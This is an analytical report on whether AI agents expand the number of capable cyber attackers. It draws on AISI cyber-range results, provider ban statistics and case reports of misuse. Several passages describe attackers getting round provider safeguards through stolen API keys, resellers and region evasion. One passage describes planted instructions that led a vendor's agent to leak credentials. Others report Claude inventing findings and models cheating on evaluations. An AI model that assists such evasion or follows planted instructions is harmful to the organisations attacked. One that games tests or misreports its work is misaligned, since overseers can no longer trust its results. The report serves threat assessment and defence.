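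AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used in an attempt added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A business account with a large budget could therefore be more dangerous than a cheap private one, because it can buy more computing power.

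But both of these ranges were small and undefended, and AISI gave the agent initial access. It also did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from such tests whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its corporate, management and research divisions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the range's protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks). The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's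 Windows computers.

Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the agent to find. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had found routes that nobody had deliberately put there:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
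| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this cyber range were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving it 12 times in a row. At these prices, an attacker would not need an employer's budget.

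AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its Critical tier for cyber capability. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

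Zero Energy fills part of the gap left by RAND's agent test. Its agents received an objective and no further help, so no human skill went into the attack once it had started. They also faced a network that experts had tried to secure. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A novice would also have to reach a starting position like the one AISI gave the agents.

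That position was better than AISI had intended because, Zorz reports, a mistake in the range's router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the ones outside. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

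AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score overstates what an agent could do to a company if the agent used a shortcut that exists only because of how researchers built the test. Exploiting a misconfigured router doesn't make the score misleading in this way, because real intruders look for such mistakes too.

The biggest remaining difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company is that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out. Speed would matter a great deal against such a team. Suppose the team has a 10% chance each hour of discovering and stopping the attack. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape notice about 1% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, the newer Astra model's time, would escape 20% of the time,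 and one as short as the fastest run would escape 57% of the time. The two Astra models are tied on Zero Energy, but in this example the newer one would be nearly 20 times as likely to succeed.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of AI defenders by running the same attack with and without them and comparing the number of flags captured. Opus 4.6 first attacked eight undefended simulated networks in one-hour sessions and captured 67 of the 164 flags, or 41%. It took every flag in the four small and medium-sized networks and 20 of the 30 flags in a 30-machine network. The researchers then placed defending agents in that network and in a six-machine network.

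AISI's engineers and security staff also spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of the institute's own defended research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because experts directed the search from the inside, it is weak evidence of what a novice outsider could do. It does show that an organisation that specialises in testing AI had left a serious weakness in its own cloud system.

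## What data on banned accounts show

Data on banned accounts show what some people tried to do on their own initiative with safeguards switched on, whereas trials show what people and agents can do when researchers set them a task. In the most detailed dataset, the typical banned account became riskier over a year by the provider's own score. It is hard to tell whether this happened because attackers changed or because the provider got better at finding the dangerous ones.

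### From a flag to a ban

A usage policy lists what a provider's customers may not do with its models. Enforcement usually starts with a flag from a classifier or a complaint from a user, both of which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes. Staff can then investigate, and the company can warn the customer or suspend or close the account. Customers can appeal against a ban. In a few cases, investigators work out who was behind an account and publish a report on the operation.

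Published cases of misuse may differ a good deal from the rest. Classifiers miss some misuse, investigators don't have time to study everything the classifiers flag, and many accounts leave too little evidence for a detailed report. Providers then choose which of the remaining cases to publicise.

False alarms, which multiply as lawful traffic grows, also limit how many malicious accounts a provider can find. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's accounts are malicious, and that its detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful accounts. Investigators have time to review 5,000 flagged accounts, which they pick at random. The table compares a provider with 10 million accounts and one with 100 million:

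| | 10 million accounts | 100 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Lawful accounts flagged | 9,999 | 99,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Malicious accounts found in 5,000 reviews | 413 | 45 |

The larger provider has the same number of malicious accounts and an equally good detector, but it bans about a ninth as many of them. The number of bans a company reports could therefore fall as the company grows, or rise as it hires more investigators, even if misuse stays the same.

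The example assumes that all the extra customers are lawful. If malicious accounts grew tenfold as well, 8.3% of flags would still be correct. Business sales are probably closer to the example, because an employer that buys accounts for its whole staff mostly adds people who want to do their jobs.

A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates as the first, it would leave 810 malicious accounts and about 100 lawful ones still flagged at the larger provider, so 89% of the flags would be correct. But in hacking, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. A penetration tester asks for many of the same things as an attacker, and a second look at the same conversation may not reveal whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

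### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The most detailed enforcement data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They analysed 832 of the accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to match the user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

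The team summarized each account's activity and picked out the techniques each summary described. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The team also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding marks for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact.

Adding the marks gives a very different result from multiplying them. An inexperienced user who means no harm might produce a working tool for attacking other computers while experimenting with a coding agent. If the three parts count equally and this user gets 0% for threat profile and 90% for each of the others, the additive score is 60 out of 100, while the multiplied score is zero.

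Guru and colleagues chose an additive score to find cases that deserve defenders' attention, including those where the intent or the victim is unclear. That is sensible for a security team, but the score therefore does not estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. An account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 30, and the number of accounts above a given score does not show how many people could complete an intrusion.

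Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two-thirds used it to write malware, and nearly as many to make malicious files or code harder to detect. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a breached network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Those 54 accounts matter more here than the 560 that wrote malware, because they were closer to a whole intrusion. The figure probably undercounts the attackers who got that far, since a ban can end an operation before its later stages, and an attacker can write a program with Claude and then use another tool inside the victim's network. But some of the 54 may have failed, because a request for help with a step does not show that the step worked.

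### Why the average account became riskier

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. If each half contained about the same number of accounts, chance would almost never produce a difference this large. Guru and colleagues see the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things with less effort, though they accept that better detection may have contributed.

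Better detection could explain the entire increase. For example, there might be 10,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, of which 2,000 are medium risk or higher and 8,000 are low risk. In the first half, the company finds and documents 10% of the riskier accounts and 5% of the others, or 200 and 400 accounts. A third of the dataset is then medium risk or higher. In the second half, it finds 25% of the riskier accounts and still 5% of the others, or 500 and 400 accounts. The share rises to 56%, although the attackers are as dangerous as before.

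The way accounts are chosen for the dataset could have a similar effect. A company that learns to block crude requests automatically has less reason to investigate the people who make them, so low-risk accounts might drop out of a dataset that includes only accounts with detailed evidence. Riskier accounts would then make up a larger share even if the company found no more of them.

Stronger models could also have raised the scores. Anthropic released several during the year, and one part of the score measures how much the model contributed. The same person making the same request could therefore have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. This would be a real increase in uplift if the extra help made attacks more likely to succeed, but it would not mean that more dangerous people had signed up.

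The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. The use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are in the direction Guru and colleagues describe, but they look small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. Stronger models, or investigators having better information about each account, seem at least as likely to explain that rise as a large change in what attackers were trying to do.

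Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by running its current detectors over any records it still has from early 2025 and rescoring both periods by the same rules. Results from a simple repeat of the study next year would be harder to interpret, because the company has used these findings to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk users. That change alone would raise the share of risky accounts in the next dataset.

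Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show this, because the share of riskier accounts can rise while their number falls. If a company banned 500 accounts in one period and 250 in the next, and the riskier share rose from 33% to 56%, the number of riskier accounts would fall from 165 to 140.

### Skill and coding agents

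The weak link between skill and risk is the finding most relevant to the size of the capable pool. Guru and colleagues rated each user's technical skill and compared it with the user's risk score, after removing skill from that score to avoid comparing it with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08).

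Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. One would expect a gap this small if AI lets unskilled people do things that used to require an expert. It also fits RAND's finding that a coding agent could solve hacking challenges with almost no expert help.

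But the study has no comparison group from before AI, and skill and risk may have been only loosely related then too. The correlation could also be weaker because the dataset includes only banned accounts. Anthropic has no reason to ban unskilled users who ask for nothing dangerous, and very skilled attackers may avoid detection. Without these two groups, skill and risk will look less closely related than they are among all users.

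Skill is also hard to judge from a conversation with an agent, because the agent does most of the technical work. An expert who types "try again" looks much like a novice who does the same. Such errors push a correlation towards zero, so the correlation of 0.28 is weak evidence that AI has levelled differences in skill. It still suggests that providers would miss many risky users if they looked only for experts.

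Four in five of the accounts used the coding agent Claude Code. This is evidence that agents attract misuse only if a smaller share of lawful customers use the same product. If 40% of lawful customers did, Claude Code users would be six times as likely as other customers to appear in the dataset, whereas at 80% the two groups would be equally likely to appear. Coding agents also leave a detailed trail of commands, which makes an account easier to match to known techniques and so more likely to be included in the dataset.

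Accounts that used only the chatbot, only the API or only coding tools had similar risk scores. Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous attackers increasingly stand out by using scaffolding that lets a model link the stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. Their best example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. The attackers built their scaffolding around Claude Code, an ordinary business product, but one campaign isn't enough to tell how often attackers do this.

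Whether the accounts belonged to individuals, companies or company employees matters even more to the question of business adoption. Guru and colleagues compare the accounts by interface but not by type of owner, so the study could include hundreds of business users or hardly any. The risk score also uses activity on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API, so it may leave out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud platform.

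### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI gave a more reassuring view midway through the period that Anthropic studied. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain new offensive capability from OpenAI's models. By then, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams, propaganda and hacking.

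OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings are compatible. OpenAI's view, like the NCSC's remark that agents give the typical attacker no new capability, is about whether attackers have new methods. Anthropic's data on skill are about who can use existing methods, which is what affects the number of capable people.

Little in OpenAI's later reports would change its view of hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, mostly covers scams and covert influence operations, which are hidden attempts to sway public opinion. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more influence operations. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another, and in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian one.

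OpenAI chooses which case studies to publish, so the five propaganda operations in these three reports don't show how many hackers it banned in the same months. They also aren't evidence that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

The February report also shows how hard it is to learn about harm from a provider's records. In two scam cases, OpenAI's main evidence of the damage was what the scammers had typed, and the company could not confirm their claims about money. Hacking cases present the same problem, because providers see requests, and sometimes an agent's commands, but often can't see what happened to the victim.

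Google's assessment has changed more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, was a little more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, describing attackers as experimenting with such malware.

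In February 2026, Google saw attackers only beginning to take an interest in building agents. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) described a shift to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously.

Google's reports cover misuse of other companies' tools as well as its own model, Gemini. That gives them a wider view than one provider's ban list, but they don't estimate how many attackers have made the shift. A handful of well-organised groups could be enough to justify the November subtitle. Google's September report bears more directly on whether the pool has grown, since Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, describes attackers with few resources gaining the reach of a state. This shows that some weak attackers have become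 stronger, but not how many.

Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of the same report includes the remark that all threat actors can now be assumed to use AI in some way. If that is even roughly true, counting attackers who use AI has become much less informative, because the count would rise as established criminals adopted new software. Once they had all done so, it would equal the total number of attackers. To detect growth in the pool, investigators would have to identify people who could not have carried out the attack before.

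### Ban totals and the missing denominator

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in a later update, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The total for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million, according to *Public Data. Public Sources* from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which reproduces Anthropic's figure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts (Anthropic, 2026).

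| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The nearly eightfold rise in bans in six months does not show that the number of attackers rose as much, because Anthropic does not break the total down by reason and the reasons it lists have changed. In 2025, it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. In 2026, it also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total could therefore include someone who signed up from an unsupported country to do their homework.

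The higher success rate for appeals suggests that Anthropic also made more mistakes, though its reviewers may have become more lenient. Cyber misuse could have risen, fallen or stayed the same during this time. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, roughly 2,600 for every account in the cyber study, which covers nearly the same period.

Calculating a ban rate also requires the total number of accounts, and the available user figures are a poor match. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. If the United States has about 300 million internet users, that is about 16 million people. Dividing Anthropic's ban total by this figure would be meaningless, because the ban total is worldwide and counts accounts rather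 than people. Still, 11.4 million bans is so large by comparison that many of the accounts were probably opened in bulk by operators who each ran a great many.

One published figure gives rule-breakers' share of the whole customer base, but by revenue rather than by number of accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing. It includes breaches of commercial terms, which need not involve any attack, and a single large customer could account for more of it than thousands of small ones. The estimate does show that enforcement can cost a provider significant revenue, and Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

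Providers can publish rates when they want to. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations. A rate based on so few is imprecise, but unlike a ban total, it can be compared with the same rate a year later.

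Measuring serious cyber misuse would take a much larger sample. If one conversation in a million involved it, a sample of 250,000 would have a 78% chance of containing no cases, and finding about 100 cases would take 100 million conversations. The provider would also have to publish separate rates for consumer and business accounts to show whether business customers are more or less likely to misuse agents. Even then, enforcement data would miss the part of the capable pool made up of people who could break into a company with an agent but have never tried.

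### Estimating the attackers nobody caught

Comparing two providers' ban lists could show roughly what share of the people misusing AI one provider has caught. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

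Suppose provider A has banned 800 attackers and provider B has banned 600, and 40 people are on both lists. A has therefore caught 40 of B's 600, or one in 15. If A has also caught one in 15 of all attackers, there must be 800 × 15 = 12,000 in total. The general formula is

total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 1,360 different people, so about 10,640 attackers would be on neither. By chance alone, the overlap could easily have been 30 or 50 instead of 40, which would give totals of 16,000 or 9,600.

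The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Attackers' choice of models breaks this assumption, because only someone who uses both A's and B's models can appear on both lists. OpenAI found that some of the people it bans use different AI models at different points in their work, and that one operator whose request ChatGPT refused apparently belonged to a group that went ahead without it.

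Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on who uses several models. Suppose there are 10,000 attackers, of whom 4,000 use only model A, 2,000 use only model B and 4,000 use both. Each provider catches a tenth of the attackers among its users. The lists then contain 800 and 600 people, with 40 on both, and the estimate is 800 × 600 / 40 = 12,000, which is too high.

Now suppose there are 100,000 attackers who all use both models, and 100 of them are so careless that each provider has a 60% chance of catching them. They would account for 36 of the 40 names that appear on both lists. The other 99,900 attackers, whom the providers rarely catch, would account for only four. The lists would again contain 800 and 600 people, but the estimate of 12,000 would be more than eight times too low. The same three numbers are therefore consistent with either 10,000 or 100,000 attackers.

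Cooperation between providers can also distort the estimate. Nimmo and colleagues say that OpenAI shares what it learns with partners where appropriate. If B bans someone because A sent a warning, the overlap grows and the estimated total falls, even though the number of attackers is the same. Failing to recognise the same person under two names shrinks the measured overlap and raises the estimate. If the providers had missed half the matches in the first example, the true overlap would be 80, and correcting for this would lower the estimate from 12,000 to 6,000.

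With ban lists from three or more providers, statisticians could estimate some of the dependence between the lists, especially if each list recorded which bans began with another company's tip. The providers would have to agree on what counts as cyber misuse and match people across lists without exposing lawful customers' data. They would also need to count people rather than accounts, since an attacker who opens a new account after every ban could otherwise make the number of attackers appear to grow.

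## Case reports: who misused agents and whose access they used

Case reports sometimes show what attackers could do before they had an AI agent, which ban totals can't show. In most of the detailed cases, the attackers already had technical training or a criminal career. At least one case comes close to showing a novice carrying out serious attacks. Several groups ran their operations on AI access they had stolen from businesses.

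### Cases from 2025

In an early case, a person in Britain used Claude to make ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a package. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Claude wrote the difficult parts, including the encryption, which the seller seemed unable to write or repair alone. The seller still had to direct the work through several versions and find customers. Anthropic described the ransomware as capable but reported no victims.

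An attacker also has to break into a network and install the ransomware, so the seller may never have been able to carry out a whole attack. The customers might have become able to, if ransomware was the one thing they lacked, and a count of AI users would miss them. But criminals could buy ransomware long before AI could write it, so one more seller probably added few capable attackers.

Another person used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent decided which data to steal and worked out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. The attacker had given it a set of preferred hacking methods, which suggests some earlier experience.

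North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at foreign companies. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it, yet their work satisfied their employers. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. AI has loosened that limit, so more people can probably now gain an employee's access under a false name. The scheme was meant to earn salaries for the regime, and about 80% of the operatives' use of Claude was consistent with doing a job, but an employee's login is also a good starting point for an intrusion.

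In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a handful of break-ins succeeded. The agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes on a task while the agent spent one to four hours on it.

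These operators were well-resourced professionals, so the agent let them do more rather than adding them to the pool of capable attackers. If people supply only 10–20% of the effort, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues, this would raise the number of attempts per attacker but not the number of attackers.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which is easier for an experienced hacker than for a beginner. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It was a much smaller obstacle a year later, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest cyber range.

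### Students, extortionists and a hacktivist

Anthropic published a longer set of cases in September 2026, about operations it had disrupted since December 2025. It concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Three of the cases bear most directly on that claim:

| | Group with two undergraduates | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Lone hacktivist |
|---|---|---|---|
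| Background | Two members studied computing at a Chinese university, and one had interned at a security company | Financially motivated criminals with links to an established extortion group | French-speaking and politically motivated, with no training or job history given |
| What the agents did | Looked for unknown software flaws, wrote and tested attack code, scouted targets | Tested stolen credentials, explored victims' systems, extracted data | Scouted targets, reviewed code, checked findings |
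| What people did | Built the workflows and took part in break-ins | Set goals, sold data, extorted victims | Chose targets and directed the agents |
| Harm | About 50 organisations targeted; student data and citizens' records stolen | More than a terabyte taken from one company, including millions of payment card records | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; political opinions among about 140,000 stolen records |

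Press coverage made the first case sound more surprising than it was. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic identified them as two members of a group and did not say how skilled the others were. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

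The two students resemble the people just below the bar in the simple model of the pool, who are the most likely to be brought into the pool by uplift. The agents may well have taken them past the bar. One automated workflow found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month, which few undergraduates could do unaided. The case is good evidence that agents can greatly extend the abilities of people with some training, but we can learn little from it about people with none.

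The ShinyHunters affiliates were already criminals, so AI mainly made them faster. In one operation, they stole login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also found that people who work this way often don't understand the systems they are stealing from and leave the details to the AI. A less experienced person could perhaps do the same with these tools, but would still need a way to sell the data or collect a ransom.

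The hacktivist is the most likely of the three to have entered the pool because of AI. Working alone in the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw. They also built a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but gives no evidence of what this person could do before. The evidence would look much the same if they were an experienced programmer who had taken up a new cause.

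Anthropic also described an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and linked it to Russian state hackers. The attackers' agents rebuilt malware automatically after security software detected it, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. This makes an already capable attacker harder to stop but does not enlarge the pool of capable attackers. Greater autonomy also did not always mean greater harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the report.

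### Cases from police and other companies

Police in Seoul have documented an attacker's background much more fully. They announced in October 2026 that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) in total from 38 of the victims, an average of about $7,200 each.

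The alleged ringleader was probably in the capable pool years before he used an agent, because he had worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks. In other respects he resembled the novice that people worry about. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), whose headline begins "'Anyone can hack' becomes reality", describes a man without an IT degree who had taught himself hacking and AI. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) adds that he studied arts and sport and learned from YouTube videos and blogs.

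The case is more useful as evidence of how much an agent can increase one attacker's output. The suspect started using a coding agent and an automated hacking tool called ARTEX at the end of August 2026, and broke into 60 organisations in the next 44 days. He had broken into about 30 others over roughly the preceding year, so his rate rose about 16-fold, from about 2.5 break-ins a month to about 41.

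Some of that increase may have other causes. By August he had a year's practice, he may have switched to easier targets, and police may have better records of recent break-ins. Still, in hardly any other case can we compare the same person before and after getting an agent. Police said attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation.

The hacker in a June 2026 case comes closer to being a true novice. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes how this person broke into 14 companies by having Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, do the hands-on work. The hacker left "gaping holes" in the work, which an expert would be less likely to do. The vague prompts are weaker evidence of inexperience, because experts can also be brief.

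That case supports RAND's inference that unskilled people can use agents to break into poorly protected systems. It also suggests that an agent may get a novice into a network without teaching them how to avoid getting caught, although a novice could ask it for help with that too. If careless novices are the easiest to catch, they will be over-represented among the novices investigators know about.

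Other recent cases show more about the scale of attacks than about the attackers' skill. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a single hacker breached the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers think the campaign cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. The title of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) suggests that the researchers did not consider the hacker a beginner. In another campaign, CyberXero used Claude Code to help steal more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

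### Attacks on Korean banks

An attack on South Korean banks shows how an attacker can combine tools from several companies. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attack hit at least five lenders and exposed customers' personal information. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) dates the break-ins to late September and early October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found records the attacker had left exposed online and concluded that the attacker probably spoke Chinese.

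According to records of the attack covered in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the attacker ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and also used Anthropic's Claude Code as scaffolding for two competitors' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Much of the coverage mentions Claude, but closing the attacker's Claude account might not have stopped them.

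Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller. Four or more businesses may therefore have contributed to one attack without any of them seeing all of it. The attack is the clearest example so far of criminals reusing the software that makes agents useful at work.

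ARTEX is a penetration testing tool, so it has lawful uses. Its Chinese developer responded to the attacks by closing the source code and ending updates, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). That article appeared on 9 October, and the Seoul suspect's break-ins continued until 13 October. Anyone who already had a copy could presumably keep using it.

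### The market in business access

Attackers who steal a company's AI access can sell it, use computing power at the company's expense, and hide behind the company's name. Hiding may matter most for a single attack, since AISI's tests suggest that the computing power for one attack is cheap. Free computing power matters more to someone who attacks hundreds of targets.

Hiding malicious requests in another customer's traffic works because providers judge an account partly by what it normally does. Suppose a company sends 100,000 lawful requests a day and an attacker with its API key adds 1,000. The malicious requests are about 1% of the account's traffic, whereas they would be all the traffic from a new account the attacker opened. The lone hacktivist operated for a month entirely on stolen keys, blending the malicious traffic with that of the keys' owners.

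Anthropic found that customers most often exposed their access keys by accident, in published code, apps and websites, where criminals constantly look for them. Other criminals steal keys with malware or during break-ins. Brokers buy the keys and supply them to fraudulent resellers, who use each one until it stops working and then replace it. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems.

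ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several victims. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company that owned the key thus helped pay for an attack on another, and investigators who traced the activity to its account would have found that company rather than the attackers.

Businesses' own agents have become another source of access. An agent often holds credentials for the systems it works with, and it can mistake instructions planted by an outsider for part of its task. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking companies used this weakness to get keys to several providers' models from an AI vendor's automated testing system, and switched to those models at once. From the same base, the attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days.

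Attacks of this kind tie misuse directly to business adoption, because every company that deploys an agent with valuable credentials gives attackers something new to steal. The attacker wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen attempts failed. Stolen keys can give an attacker the same access as the customer, but not necessarily access to models the customer cannot use.

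Some sellers cheat their customers as well. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

Resale also makes it much harder to count users, because the number of accounts can be far larger or far smaller than the number of people behind them. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly, that is between five and six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary light use. In another case, a single account served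 more than a dozen unrelated customers.

More business customers probably means more stolen keys. If one key in 1,000 leaks, an increase from one million business keys to five million raises the number of leaked keys from 1,000 to 5,000. But this adds attackers only if a shortage of keys was stopping people. One key can serve many people, and consumer accounts are cheap. The people who gain most are those a provider has banned or whose country it doesn't serve. For other attackers, a larger supply mainly makes misuse cheaper and harder to trace.

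### Five biological cases

The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. All five got round its limits on which countries can use Claude:

| Research | How the researchers reached Claude | Claude's help | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, for a military research institute | A platform serving dozens of life scientists | Editing research documents | Blocked a request for help with a grant application |
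| Avian influenza in mammals | One researcher, through a server in the United States | Data analysis, study design, editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller serving more than a dozen customers | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venoms, mainly for new medicines | An account in an unsupported region | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones | Little effect |
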